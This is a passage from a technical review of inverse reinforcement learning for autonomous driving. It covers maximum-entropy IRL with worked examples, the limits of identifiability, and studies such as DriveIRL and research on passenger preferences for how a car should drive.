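The researchers tested the method in a simulated highway where the car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. One of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The 15 features recorded the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. The table gives the collision feature, which is roughly the share of time spent in a collision, and the learned reward for colliding.

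| Demonstrated style | Collisions, driver | Collisions, learned policy | Learned reward for colliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | +0.009 |

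The learned policies reproduced each driving style, although Abbeel and Ng chose each policy by inspecting the collection, which favours the method. The driver in the last row did not care about collisions, yet the learned reward for them is slightly positive, so the weights don't reliably show a driver's real preferences. The collision reward has little effect on the policy because the reward for being in the middle lane is much larger, at 0.813.

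Matching features also leaves open how often the car should choose each manoeuvre. Suppose a driver can change lanes in four ways, with jerk and delay features of A (4, 1), B (2, 2), C (1, 4) and D (3, 3), and the demonstrations average (2.5, 2.5). Using A and C equally often gives this average, and so does using B and D equally often. Abbeel and Ng's method can end with a mixture of this kind, in which the car picks one policy at random before each drive and keeps to it.

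### The least committed distribution

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this ambiguity with a principle from statistical physics. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated features, they choose the one with the highest entropy,

$$H(p)=-\sum_{\tau}p(\tau)\ln p(\tau)$$

which measures how evenly the distribution spreads its probability. In the example, using A and C half the time each has an entropy of 0.69, and so does using B and D. Giving each of the four lane changes a probability of one quarter also averages (2.5, 2.5), and its entropy is 1.39. That is the highest possible value for four options, so maximum entropy selects it. The features give no reason to think that this driver prefers A and C to B and D, and the chosen distribution does not add one.

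For other averages, calculus gives the answer. The distribution must satisfy two constraints. Its expected features must equal the demonstrated average $\tilde f$, and its probabilities must add up to 1. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a price to breaking each constraint and maximises

$$-\sum_{\tau}p(\tau)\ln p(\tau)-\theta\cdot\Big(\sum_{\tau}p(\tau)f(\tau)-\tilde f\Big)-\lambda\Big(\sum_{\tau}p(\tau)-1\Big)$$

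Here $f(\tau)$ lists the features of trajectory $\tau$, $\theta$ holds one price for each feature, and $\lambda$ is the price for the total probability. At the maximum, a tiny change in the probability of any single trajectory makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to $p(\tau)$ is zero:

$$-\ln p(\tau)-1-\theta\cdot f(\tau)-\lambda=0$$

Solving for $p(\tau)$ gives

$$p(\tau)=\frac{e^{-\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\tau}e^{-\theta\cdot f(\tau)}$$

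The normalising sum $Z$ absorbs the constants and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The components of $\theta$ are the weights of a cost function, $C(\tau)=\theta\cdot f(\tau)$. Two trajectories with the same cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less likely.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assigns probabilities to whole trajectories rather than to separate decisions. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes from one place to another. One leaves the starting point on its own road, while the other two share a road and divide later. The maximum-entropy formula gives each route a probability of one third. A model that applies the same kind of formula separately at each junction gives the lone route 50% and the other two 25% each. It also gives the routes different probabilities for the return journey.

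This derivation assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. On an icy road, the same steering can lead to different trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues handled this case with an informal argument, and Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) later gave a rigorous derivation in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They choose the distribution that matches the features and otherwise stays as close as possible to what the environment's randomness would produce. This multiplies each trajectory's probability by the chance that the environment produces it, given the driver's actions.

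### Adjusting the weights

The weights still have to match the demonstrations. A program starts with a guess and raises the average log probability of the demonstrated trajectories, which is

$$L(\theta)=-\theta\cdot\tilde f-\ln Z(\theta)$$

The derivative of $\ln Z$ is minus the expected features, because each trajectory contributes its features in proportion to its probability. The gradient, which gives the direction of steepest increase, is therefore

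$$\nabla L(\theta)=\sum_{\tau}p(\tau)f(\tau)-\tilde f$$

or expected features minus demonstrated features. (Ziebart and colleagues work with rewards, so their signs are the other way round.) If the current weights predict more jerk than the driver produced, the driver must mind jerk more than the weights imply, and the jerk weight goes up. If they predict less delay than the driver accepted, the delay weight goes down. When the features match, the gradient is zero and the adjustment stops. The function $L$ has no lower peaks on which the program could get stuck.

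Suppose only lane changes A, B and C are possible and the demonstrations average (1.5, 3). With weights of 1 for jerk and 1 for delay, the costs are 5, 4 and 5. Exponentiating the negative costs gives 0.0067, 0.0183 and 0.0067, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the table.

| Lane change | Jerk, delay | Probability, θ = (1, 1) | Probability, θ = (1.36, 0.61) |
|---|---|---|---|
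| A | 4, 1 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| B | 2, 2 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| C | 1, 4 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Expected features | | 2.21, 2.21 | 1.60, 2.96 |

The expected features, (2.21, 2.21), have more jerk and less delay than the driver's, (1.5, 3), so the gradient is (0.71, −0.79). A step of size 0.5 adds half of this to the weights, which become (1.36, 0.61). The abrupt lane change A is now unlikely, and the expected features have moved most of the way to the driver's.

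Further steps bring them closer, but in this example the weights never settle. The average (1.5, 3) lies halfway between B and C, so only a driver who never uses A can produce it, but the formula gives every trajectory some probability. With weights of (2, 1), A still has a probability of 2.4%, and with (4, 2) it has 0.1%. The weights therefore keep growing, but more and more slowly, and the jerk weight approaches twice the delay weight. Real datasets can cause the same problem when a driver never does something that is possible in the model. A penalty on large weights stops the growth. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) adds one based on the squares of the weights to prevent overfitting.

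### A sum over every route

A real car has far more possible trajectories than the three in the example. If it chose among 15 combinations of steering and acceleration ten times a second, it would have about $10^{35}$ over three seconds. The sum $Z$ and the expected features, which change at every step, both depend on all of them.

Dynamic programming avoids listing every route on a road map. Ziebart and colleagues treat each road segment as a state and each turn onto another segment as an action. Their program works backwards from the destination and stores one number for each segment, the sum of $e^{-\text{cost}}$ over all routes from that segment to the destination.

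Suppose a driver can take a direct road to the destination with a cost of 1, or a road with a cost of 0.5 to a junction. From the junction, two roads with costs of 0.5 and 1 lead to the destination. The number stored at the junction is $e^{-0.5}+e^{-1}=0.974$. The number at the start is $e^{-1}+e^{-0.5}\times0.974=0.959$, which equals the sum of $e^{-\text{cost}}$ over the three routes. The probability of taking the direct road is $e^{-1}/0.959$, or 38%. A forward pass through the map uses these probabilities to calculate how often the driver would use each segment, which gives the expected features.

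The saving grows with the size of the map. With 20 junctions in a row and two roads from each to the next, there are more than a million routes but only 40 roads to process.

Snoswell and colleagues found that the published algorithm only approximates the expected features, and that most online implementations copy this approximation. Ziebart confirmed to them that the algorithm is approximate. They wrote an exact version that also handles demonstrations of different lengths, and it recovered rewards more accurately in their experiments.

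### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove more than 100,000 miles (160,000 km) over 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments and 900,000 turns between them. The researchers discarded trips that were very short, roundabout or noisy, then used 20% of the rest for training and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

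The 22 features were the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed range and on roads with each number of lanes, plus the number of turns of each kind. The researchers assumed that the weights did not depend on the destination, so they could learn one set of weights from all the trips. To save time, the program compared each trip only with reasonably good routes between the same two places.

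Each model then predicted the route of every test trip from its start and end points. The table compares the predictions with the routes the drivers took. The last column applies only to models that give probabilities.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | |
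| Separate choice at each junction, likeliest route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Separate choice at each junction, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum-entropy IRL did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. On the route-distance measure, however, most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning costs from drivers at all, and the maximum-entropy form beat the next best model by about one percentage point. Its advantage was larger in the probabilities, with the real route typically about 2.9 times as likely under this model as under the one that treats junctions separately.

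Ziebart and colleagues could estimate the probability that a driver was heading to each of five possible destinations. They compared how inefficient the route so far would be for each one and combined this with how often drivers went there. If the driver started out westward, the eastern destinations became improbable.

The experiment used ordinary working trips, including their mistakes and detours, and a large test set. But it covered the choice of streets, not how a car moves along them, and its features left out the time of day and the weather.

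### Trajectories without a road map

A car's motion is continuous and doesn't come divided into segments. A program could divide position, heading, speed and acceleration into steps, but position needs two coordinates, so 100 steps for each of the five quantities would give 10 billion states. Researchers have therefore replaced the full sum over trajectories with samples, a local approximation, or a single trajectory.

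Sampling replaces the sum over every trajectory with a sum over a limited set of candidates. Huang and colleagues justify this by assuming that drivers also imagine a few options, such as changing lanes or staying in lane at various speeds, predict how each would turn out, and pick one with a probability given by the maximum-entropy formula. Their program generates smooth candidates from polynomial curves. They also found it critical to predict how the surrounding vehicles would respond, including any braking that the car would force on them.

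The sampler in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) first finds collision-free paths past obstacles and smooths them into curves a car can follow. It then samples many speeds along each path, including speeds for yielding and for going first if another vehicle is approaching the same point.

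The learned weights depend on which candidate trajectories are sampled, because each candidate takes a share of the probability. A trajectory that costs 5 more than the best one is 148 times less likely, but if there are a thousand such trajectories, the model predicts that the driver will choose one of them 87% of the time. With weights of (1, 1), a sampler that produced ten near-copies of lane change B and one each of A and C would raise B's combined probability from 58% to 93%. The expected jerk would fall from 2.21 to 2.03, and the jerk weight would rise too slowly. To counter this, Wu and colleagues divide the range of each feature into bins and resample so that every bin holds about the same number of trajectories.

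The candidate trajectories also need to include one close to the driver's own. If the driver's jerk is lower than that of every candidate, no weights can match it, and the jerk weight grows until a penalty on large weights stops it.

The local approximation looks only at trajectories close to the demonstrated one. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, treat the cost around the demonstration as a bowl, a quadratic function whose exponential has a known total. In terms of costs, their approximation is

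$$\ln p(\tau)\approx-\tfrac12\,g^{\top}H^{-1}g+\tfrac12\ln|H|-\tfrac{d}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

where $g$ is the slope of the cost at the demonstrated trajectory, $H$ describes how steeply the sides of the bowl rise, and $d$ is the number of action values in the trajectory. A demonstration is likely if it lies near the bottom of a steep bowl.

Suppose that the cost is $\theta u^2$, where $u$ is the distance from the lane centre in metres, and the driver was 0.2 metres off centre. Then $g=0.4\theta$ and $H=2\theta$, and the formula becomes $-0.04\theta+\tfrac12\ln(2\theta)$ plus a constant, which is highest at $\theta=12.5$. A smaller weight would make much larger deviations likely, and a larger one would make the driver's 0.2 metres unlikely.

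Levine and Koltun's method only needs demonstrations that small changes would not improve, even if better ones exist. They give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. In a planar navigation task, their method found the right behaviour from such demonstrations, while the older maximum-entropy algorithm did not, no matter how many it received.

They also tested it on human driving in a simulator with continuous steering, throttle and brakes, using sixteen 13-second examples. The features were the car's speed, its distance from the lane centres and its position relative to other cars. The table compares trajectories planned with the learned costs against human drives that were not used for learning. "Close" means within two car lengths.

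| Style | Average speed, learned / human | Time close behind others, learned / human | Time close in front of others, learned / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 158.1 / 158.2 km/h | 3.5 / 3.5 s | 12.5 / 16.7 s |
| Evasive | 150.1 / 149.5 km/h | 7.2 / 4.5 s | 3.7 / 2.8 s |
| Tailgating | 97.5 / 115.3 km/h | 111.0 / 99.5 s | 0.0 / 7.0 s |

Levine and Koltun describe the two sets as similar, and the three styles are easy to tell apart in the learned driving. But the learned tailgater drove 18 km/h slower than the human tailgater.

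The method cannot use information about distant alternatives. If a driver waits behind a lorry, overtaking is one such alternative, so the method cannot treat the demonstration as evidence that the driver rejected it. The features must also change smoothly, which rules out one that jumps from 0 to 1 when the car crosses a line. Wu and colleagues add that real drivers' trajectories are often not locally optimal, particularly when nobody knows the right features in advance. They also note that the slopes and curvatures take a long time to calculate for long trajectories.

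The shortcut that takes the least computation replaces the expected features with those of the single most likely trajectory. The program plans the lowest-cost trajectory for the current weights, compares its features with the demonstrated average and adjusts the weights. In the example with three lane changes, weights of (1, 1) give B the lowest cost, with features (2, 2). The difference from the demonstrated average of (1.5, 3) is (0.5, −1), and a step of size 0.5 gives weights of (1.25, 0.5). Now C has the lowest cost, with features (1, 4). The next difference is (−0.5, 1), which returns the weights to (1, 1). The program would alternate between B and C forever, because no single lane change has the demonstrated average features.

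Taking smaller and smaller steps would end the alternation near the weights that make B and C equally good. The shortcut also works better when drivers are consistent and the planner can choose from a continuous range of trajectories, since one of them may then match the average closely. Huang and colleagues list two earlier driving studies that used the shortcut, but they consider its assumption too strong because people's driving can be imperfect and a situation can have several good solutions. Re-optimising long trajectories at every step is also slow. Wu and colleagues compared their sampling method with this shortcut and with Levine and Koltun's approximation, using recordings of cars at roundabouts. They report that sampling predicted the drivers' trajectories more accurately.

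### What the recordings leave undetermined

Maximum entropy selects a single distribution over trajectories, but several cost functions can produce that distribution. With the taxi features, for example, each road segment belongs to one road type and one speed range, so a route's miles add up to the same total whether they are counted by road type or by speed range. Adding 5 to the cost per mile of every road type and subtracting 5 from the cost per mile of every speed range therefore leaves the cost of each route unchanged. Both sets of weights predict the same routes in Pittsburgh, so the test trips can't be used to tell which is right.

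The overall size of the weights reflects both how much a driver minds jerk and delay and how consistently the driver chooses, and the two can't be separated using the recordings. Weights of (10, 10) express the same preference for lane change B as (1, 1), but they raise its probability from 58% to 99.99%. Scaling all the weights equally doesn't affect a planner that always takes the lowest-cost trajectory.

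An average can also hide differences between drivers. Demonstrations that average (1.5, 3) may come from one driver who alternates between B and C, or from two drivers, one who always chooses B and another who always chooses C. Wu and colleagues assume that all the drivers in a dataset share one set of weights, and describe the result as an average. Huang and colleagues estimated separate weights for each driver and predicted highway driving more accurately than with shared weights.

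Other differences matter only when the car's surroundings change. For example, a cost function could add 1,000 whenever the driver steers towards the left lane and subtract 1,000 when the car comes back. On trips that end in the right lane, the two amounts cancel, so the function explains the recordings exactly as well as one without them. Such additions are called potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a fixed environment, rewards are identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward in situations that the demonstrator never reaches.

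Suppose the planner uses this cost function on an icy road, where one in a hundred attempts to change lanes fails. A failed attempt incurs the charge but not the refund, which adds an average of 10 to the cost of each attempt. That could outweigh the benefit of overtaking, even where the original driver would have overtaken. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that even a very small change in how the environment responds can have this effect, because the hidden charge can be arbitrarily large. The same happens if the planner discounts future costs at a slightly different rate than IRL assumed.

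This is a worst case. A cost function made only of jerk and delay has no term that could contain such a penalty, which is a good reason to use a few physically meaningful features. But if the drivers avoided a lane because of its potholes, and no feature records potholes, the program will fit their choice by adjusting the weights on jerk or delay, and the car will then use the wrong weights on smooth roads.

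Recordings from different conditions can reduce the ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that demonstrations under two different discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant if the demonstrator has the same reward in both and chooses actions according to the maximum-entropy model. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are not enough when hidden charges and refunds in one produce the same costs as a different set in the other. Recordings from dry and icy roads would probably help, but a driver who becomes more cautious on ice has different costs on the two surfaces.

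Recordings of ordinary driving can't determine the cost of events that careful drivers never cause. If a collision cost 100 more than the alternative, the formula would make it about $10^{43}$ times less likely, and no dataset could distinguish that cost from a cost of 1,000. On a clear road, either value keeps the car away from others. But a planner choosing between hitting a parked car and mounting the pavement needs to know how the costs of those two actions compare. Wu and colleagues' sampler discards every path that leads to a collision, so their learned weights offer no guidance when every available path leads to one.

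## Did the recovered costs produce comfortable driving?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has reproduced how smoothly or briskly particular people drive, at least as measured by speeds, distances and accelerations. There is less evidence that passengers find the resulting driving comfortable.

In 2015 Markus Kuderer, Shilpa Gulati and Wolfram Burgard applied maximum-entropy IRL to this problem in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*. Some passengers like sporty driving with strong acceleration and others prefer a relaxed ride, and setting a planner's weights by hand for each passenger is tedious. Kuderer and colleagues proposed having a program fit the weights to a recording of the user's own driving.

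### Nine features and eight minutes of driving

Their planner represents a trajectory as a quintic spline, a chain of short curves in which each coordinate of the car's position is a fifth-degree polynomial of time. Each polynomial has six coefficients, just enough to fix the position, velocity and acceleration at both ends of a curve, so the curves join without a sudden jump in acceleration.

Each trajectory has nine features: acceleration, sideways acceleration, jerk, sideways jerk, curvature, deviation from the desired speed, distance from the lane centre, closeness to other vehicles, and following too close behind the vehicle ahead. The formulas for acceleration, jerk and following distance are

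$$f_{\text{acc}}=\int\lVert r''(t)\rVert^2\,dt,\qquad f_{\text{jerk}}=\int\lVert r'''(t)\rVert^2\,dt,\qquad f_{\text{follow}}=\int\max\big(0,\hat d-d(t)\big)\,dt$$

where $r(t)$ is the car's position at time $t$, primes denote derivatives, $d(t)$ is the distance to the vehicle ahead and $\hat d$ is the distance the driver wants to keep. If $\hat d$ is 40 metres and the car follows 25 metres behind a lorry for ten seconds, the following feature is 150 metre-seconds. At 50 metres it is zero.

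A lane change shows how the weights encode a style. The smoothest way to move sideways by a distance $D$ in $T$ seconds has a total squared jerk of $720D^2/T^5$. For a lane 3.5 metres wide, that is 2.8 if the manoeuvre takes five seconds and 36 if it takes three. The highest sideways acceleration rises from 0.8 to 2.2 metres per second squared. The jerk feature alone would favour an endless lane change, but the lane feature works against it, because it grows roughly in proportion to the time the car spends between lane centres. If only these two features counted, the cheapest duration would be

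$$T=\left(\frac{3600\,D^2}{c}\cdot\frac{w_{\text{jerk}}}{w_{\text{lane}}}\right)^{1/6}$$

where $c$ is the amount that each second adds to the lane feature. A driver who takes five seconds therefore has a ratio of jerk weight to lane weight about 21 times as high as one who takes three. Doubling the jerk weight lengthens the lane change by only 12%. A short recording can thus be enough to separate a brisk driver from a relaxed one, even if it leaves each driver's exact weights uncertain.

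Several drivers each recorded about eight minutes of driving on a US highway. The program adjusted the weights using the single-trajectory shortcut from the previous section, and the weights settled after about 30 steps. On held-out trajectories, the learned costs distinguished the styles of two drivers.

The car drove with the learned costs only in simulation, and no passenger rated its comfort. The experiment supports the claim that a few minutes of driving can reveal how hard a person brakes, accelerates and turns, but concluding that the ride would be comfortable requires assuming that people want the same accelerations as passengers that they produce as drivers.

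The shortcut was also slow. When Wu and colleagues later applied it to 80 recordings of cars crossing a roundabout, it took 1,800 minutes of computing, compared with 6 minutes for their own sampling method.

### Replacing an expert's hand-tuned weights

In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) tested at Volkswagen whether learning could replace the engineer who sets a planner's weights. Their planner generates about 4,000 candidate trajectories in each planning cycle, and a motion-planning expert had already tuned its weights. The 12 features included acceleration, jerk, the distance to kerbs and lane centres, and a penalty for creeping forward where a full stop would be better.

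The researchers learned separate weights for straight and curved roads, then measured how far the planned trajectories were from a human driver's path on other stretches of road. Learning reduced the average distance by 73% on straight roads and 43% on curves when it started from random weights, and by 22% and 4% when it started from the expert's weights.

The 22% and 4% are the relevant figures for a company that already employs an expert, but they make the learned weights look somewhat better than they are. The expert had tuned one set of weights for driving in general, whereas each learned set had to suit only one kind of road. The team had also switched off object recognition, so the planner did not have to deal with other vehicles. After every planning cycle, the program put the car back on the human driver's path, which kept errors from accumulating.

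A second paper by the same team, *Driving Style Encoder* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019), reported that one set of weights does not suit all situations. For example, a car should keep to the centre of a straight road but may leave it in a bend. The team therefore trained a neural network to choose new weights for 15 features in every planning cycle, based on the trajectories the planner had considered in the previous one. On streets in central Hamburg, they compared the network with weights learned separately for each of four situations. The network's trajectories were 13% closer to the human path when the car stopped and started at traffic lights. They were about as close in sharp turns and in turns at traffic lights, but further away in plain lane following, where the network varied the weights more than necessary.

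Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, object that Kuderer's study and *Driving with Style* either ignored other road users or assumed that they behaved very simply, such as by keeping a constant speed. Their planner uses a neural network to predict how the surrounding traffic would respond to each of 10 to 30 candidate trajectories, then scores the candidates with learned weights for speed, comfort and risk. On recordings of city driving, its choices were closer to the human drivers' than those of the other planners they tested.

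Other methods learn where a car should drive instead of how it should move. Wulfmeier's *Efficient Supervision for Robot Learning* describes a neural network that turns a lidar scan into a cost map, with a cost for each patch of ground around the car. The network learned without hand-designed features from 25,000 trajectory samples, which 13 drivers produced over a year and 120 km. The maps were better than hand-made cost functions at identifying drivable paths and predicting where people drove, and they were robust to badly calibrated sensors. They work less well among moving objects, because the planning step uses only the first scan of each trajectory. They also can't penalise jerk, because it depends on how the car crosses each patch of ground.

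### One set of costs or one for each driver

Kuderer's idea of personal weights matters only if drivers differ enough to justify them. Huang and colleagues tested this on 100 cars recorded on US Highway 101, half of which changed lanes. They measured the distance between a driver's real position after five seconds and the nearest of the model's three most likely trajectories. The average error was 2.07 metres with personal weights and 2.68 metres with one set of weights for everybody. Standard hand-written rules for following and changing lanes had an error of 4.50 metres, and a car that kept its speed had an error of 4.99 metres.

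The advantage of personal weights is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers cut each car's recording, 50 to 70 seconds long, into 50 five-second clips, then chose 35 at random for training and 15 for testing. The clips add up to 250 seconds, so they must overlap heavily, and most test clips share several seconds with a training clip. The shared weights came from only 20 of the cars and didn't benefit from this overlap in the same way. When the program had to forecast the surrounding traffic instead of reading its movements from the recording, the gap between personal and shared weights shrank from about 60 centimetres to about 40. The comparison with the hand-written rules also favoured the learned models, which had three attempts while the rules produced one trajectory.

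The study is also limited as evidence about comfort. The recorded movements were so noisy that their jerk bore little relation to that of the planner's smooth curves. The researchers therefore replaced each human trajectory with a polynomial curve that had the same start and end. The learned jerk weights describe those curves and don't reflect any small corrections the driver made.

Some methods fall between one set of weights for everybody and a separate set for each driver. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, learn a distribution of cost functions, because most earlier IRL methods couldn't capture the variety in human driving. Menner, Berntorp and Di Cairano (2019), in *Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning*, start from requirements, such as keeping a certain speed, and learn how far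 a driver tolerates departures from them. They model the departures as a bell curve, which amounts to a cost on the squared departure with a weight of $1/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the typical departure. A driver whose speed varies twice as much therefore has a quarter of the weight on speed. Simulator sessions with only four drivers suggested that this model suits human driving.

The choice of features matters as much as the choice of drivers. Maximilian Naumann, Liting Sun and colleagues studied the choice of features in a 2020 paper, *On the Suitability of Cost Functions for Explaining and Imitating Human Driving Behavior*. When Huang and colleagues left out the feature for how much a car makes the traffic behind it brake, the error rose from 2.68 to 3.41 metres with shared weights and from 2.07 to 2.20 metres with personal weights. Drivers apparently give some weight to the inconvenience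 they cause others.

The weight on comfort can also change with the situation. From roundabout recordings, Wu and colleagues learned one set of weights for cars with the road to themselves and another for cars merging into traffic. With the weight on forward acceleration and braking fixed at 1, the jerk weight was 0.363 for free driving and 0.007 for merging. Drivers may care much less about smoothness when merging, but the two sets of recordings came from different roundabouts. Jerk and acceleration also tend to rise together, so the program can move weight from one to the other with little effect on the predicted trajectories.

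### DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip

The strongest test of learned costs on a real car comes from Motional, a self-driving company. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a planner called DriveIRL, which works in three steps:

1. A hand-written program generates 50 to 150 trajectories along the route, from a hard brake to a moderate acceleration.
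2. A safety filter removes those that would not leave enough room to stop. It assumes that the car follows the trajectory for one second and then brakes firmly, while the vehicles around it brake harder.
3. A neural network with about 88,700 weights scores the remaining trajectories, and the car follows the best one.

Only the third step uses learning. The network's inputs are the time to collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, the highest jerk, the highest sideways acceleration, the speed limit, and how well the trajectory continues the car's motion over the past second. It trained on about 556 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, with a maximum-entropy loss. The team removed every recording with a lane change because they wanted good lane following.

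The table shows results from 3,000 ten-second simulations in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements. Comfort and safety are scores from 0 to 1, and the last column measures the distance from the human's path, plus a penalty when the car points in a different direction from the human's.

| Driver | Comfort | Safety | Collision rate | Distance from human path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
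| Human | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 0.815 | 0.930 | 0.001 | 2.20 |
| DriveIRL without safety filter | 0.830 | 0.916 | 0.003 | 2.35 |
| Hand-written car-following rule | 0.898 | 0.891 | 0.005 | 4.48 |
| Constant speed along the lane | 0.992 | 0.669 | 0.161 | 3.96 |

DriveIRL was safer than the hand-written rule and stayed much closer to the human path, but it had a lower comfort score. A high comfort score doesn't guarantee a comfortable ride, however. The constant-speed car scored higher than the human despite having by far the most collisions, because a car that holds its speed while the one ahead brakes has almost no jerk until it crashes. NVIDIA's comfort score for PilotNet, which depends on sideways jerk, has the same flaw.

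Most of DriveIRL's comfort deficit probably came from its candidate trajectories and the simulator rather than the learned costs. In a separate six-second test, the human scored 0.962 for comfort and the network's chosen trajectory scored 0.851. The candidate closest to the human's path scored 0.880, so about three-quarters of the gap already existed among the candidates. The simulator also moved the car instantly from point to point, which exaggerated jerk in some cases.

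The researchers trained versions of the network with one feature missing to find out what each feature contributed. Comfort fell from 0.840 to 0.825 without the jerk feature, but to 0.697 without the feature that compares a trajectory with the car's recent motion. A planner that picks a new trajectory several times a second can jolt passengers if successive trajectories differ, even when each one is smooth.

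The training target had a still larger effect. The network normally learned to prefer the candidate closest to the human's path. When it learned from the human's exact path instead, comfort fell to 0.553. None of the planner's candidate curves has the small irregularities of a real drive, so learning to prefer those irregularities does not help the planner choose between candidates.

On the Las Vegas Strip, which has dense traffic, sudden cut-ins and busy hotel entrances, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the safety filter. The safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour and otherwise only where the test rules required it, for example at construction zones and bus stops. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the safety driver took over only where the rules required it. These runs are short, but they show that learned costs can control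 a car in heavy traffic. Phan-Minh and colleagues report no passenger ratings.

### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Learning from a person's own driving assumes that people want to be driven the way they drive. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile course with merges, exits, turns and slow vehicles. At a later session, the students rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another student's. The researchers didn't tell them that one style was their own, and changed the scenery so that they wouldn't recognise the drive. The students rated each ride for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

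The researchers also calculated how defensively each student drove, from measures such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. The students preferred a style significantly more defensive than their own. They tended to think the style they preferred was their own, but there was little correlation between the style they thought was theirs and how they actually drove.

Fitting costs to such a student's driving would recover the student's habits accurately and produce a car that the student finds too aggressive. Asking people to demonstrate the style they prefer might not help either, because they may be unable to. The preferences also depended on the driving situation, which adds to the evidence from Hamburg and the roundabouts against using a single set of weights.

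Basu and colleagues had a small sample of 15 students, 12 of them under 25. The students sat at a table in front of a classroom projection screen, so they could see that the car was close to the one ahead but could not feel it brake. They could judge mostly distance and speed, and their ratings don't measure jerk, which most of the IRL studies treat as the core of comfort. DriveIRL's constant-speed car has the reverse problem, because its physical measures look excellent but the view through the windscreen would be frightening.

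A survey agrees with the simulator study. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* found that most people prefer a car that drives like a less aggressive version of themselves. People who trust AI and self-driving cars at least somewhat were the exception, and expected the car to drive much as they do. Among the others, more aggressive drivers expected a more aggressive car. These are stated expectations, and the students in Basu's study were often wrong about how they themselves drove.

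Together, the two studies suggest starting from a person's own costs and then making them more cautious. This is easy with a cost function, because an engineer can raise the weight on following distance or jerk and leave the rest alone, whereas a cloned network has no separate weight for either. Engineers would have to learn from passengers how much to raise the weight, for example from the moments when a passenger takes over. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes Lesson Learning, a 2025 framework by Hu and colleagues that applies IRL-style apprenticeship learning to takeovers to refine a car's safety constraints step by step.

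### Do learned costs transfer better than copied actions?

Wu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether inferred preferences hold on a new road. They learned costs from cars at roundabouts, then used them without further training to predict how drivers would move at other merging points with a different road layout. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and real trajectories.

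| Method | Driving freely: same road | Driving freely: new road | Merging: same road | Merging: new road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled trajectories | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| Single best trajectory (Kuderer's method) | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Local approximation | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Neural network that learns its own features | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 |

The first three methods use a few hand-chosen features, such as speed, acceleration and jerk. Their errors hardly grew for merging cars but became three to four times as large for cars driving freely. The neural network's errors were much larger to begin with, and grew about twelvefold for free driving and threefold for merging. It had only 80 training trajectories for free driving and 150 pairs for merging, which Wu and colleagues consider too few for such a network.

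All four methods are forms of IRL, so the comparison is evidence for hand-chosen physical features over learned ones when data is scarce. It doesn't include a cloned policy, and neither do the comparisons in *Driving with Style* or the DriveIRL paper. Cloned drivers can also cope with new streets, as Codevilla and colleagues' best network did in the empty new town of the NoCrash tests.

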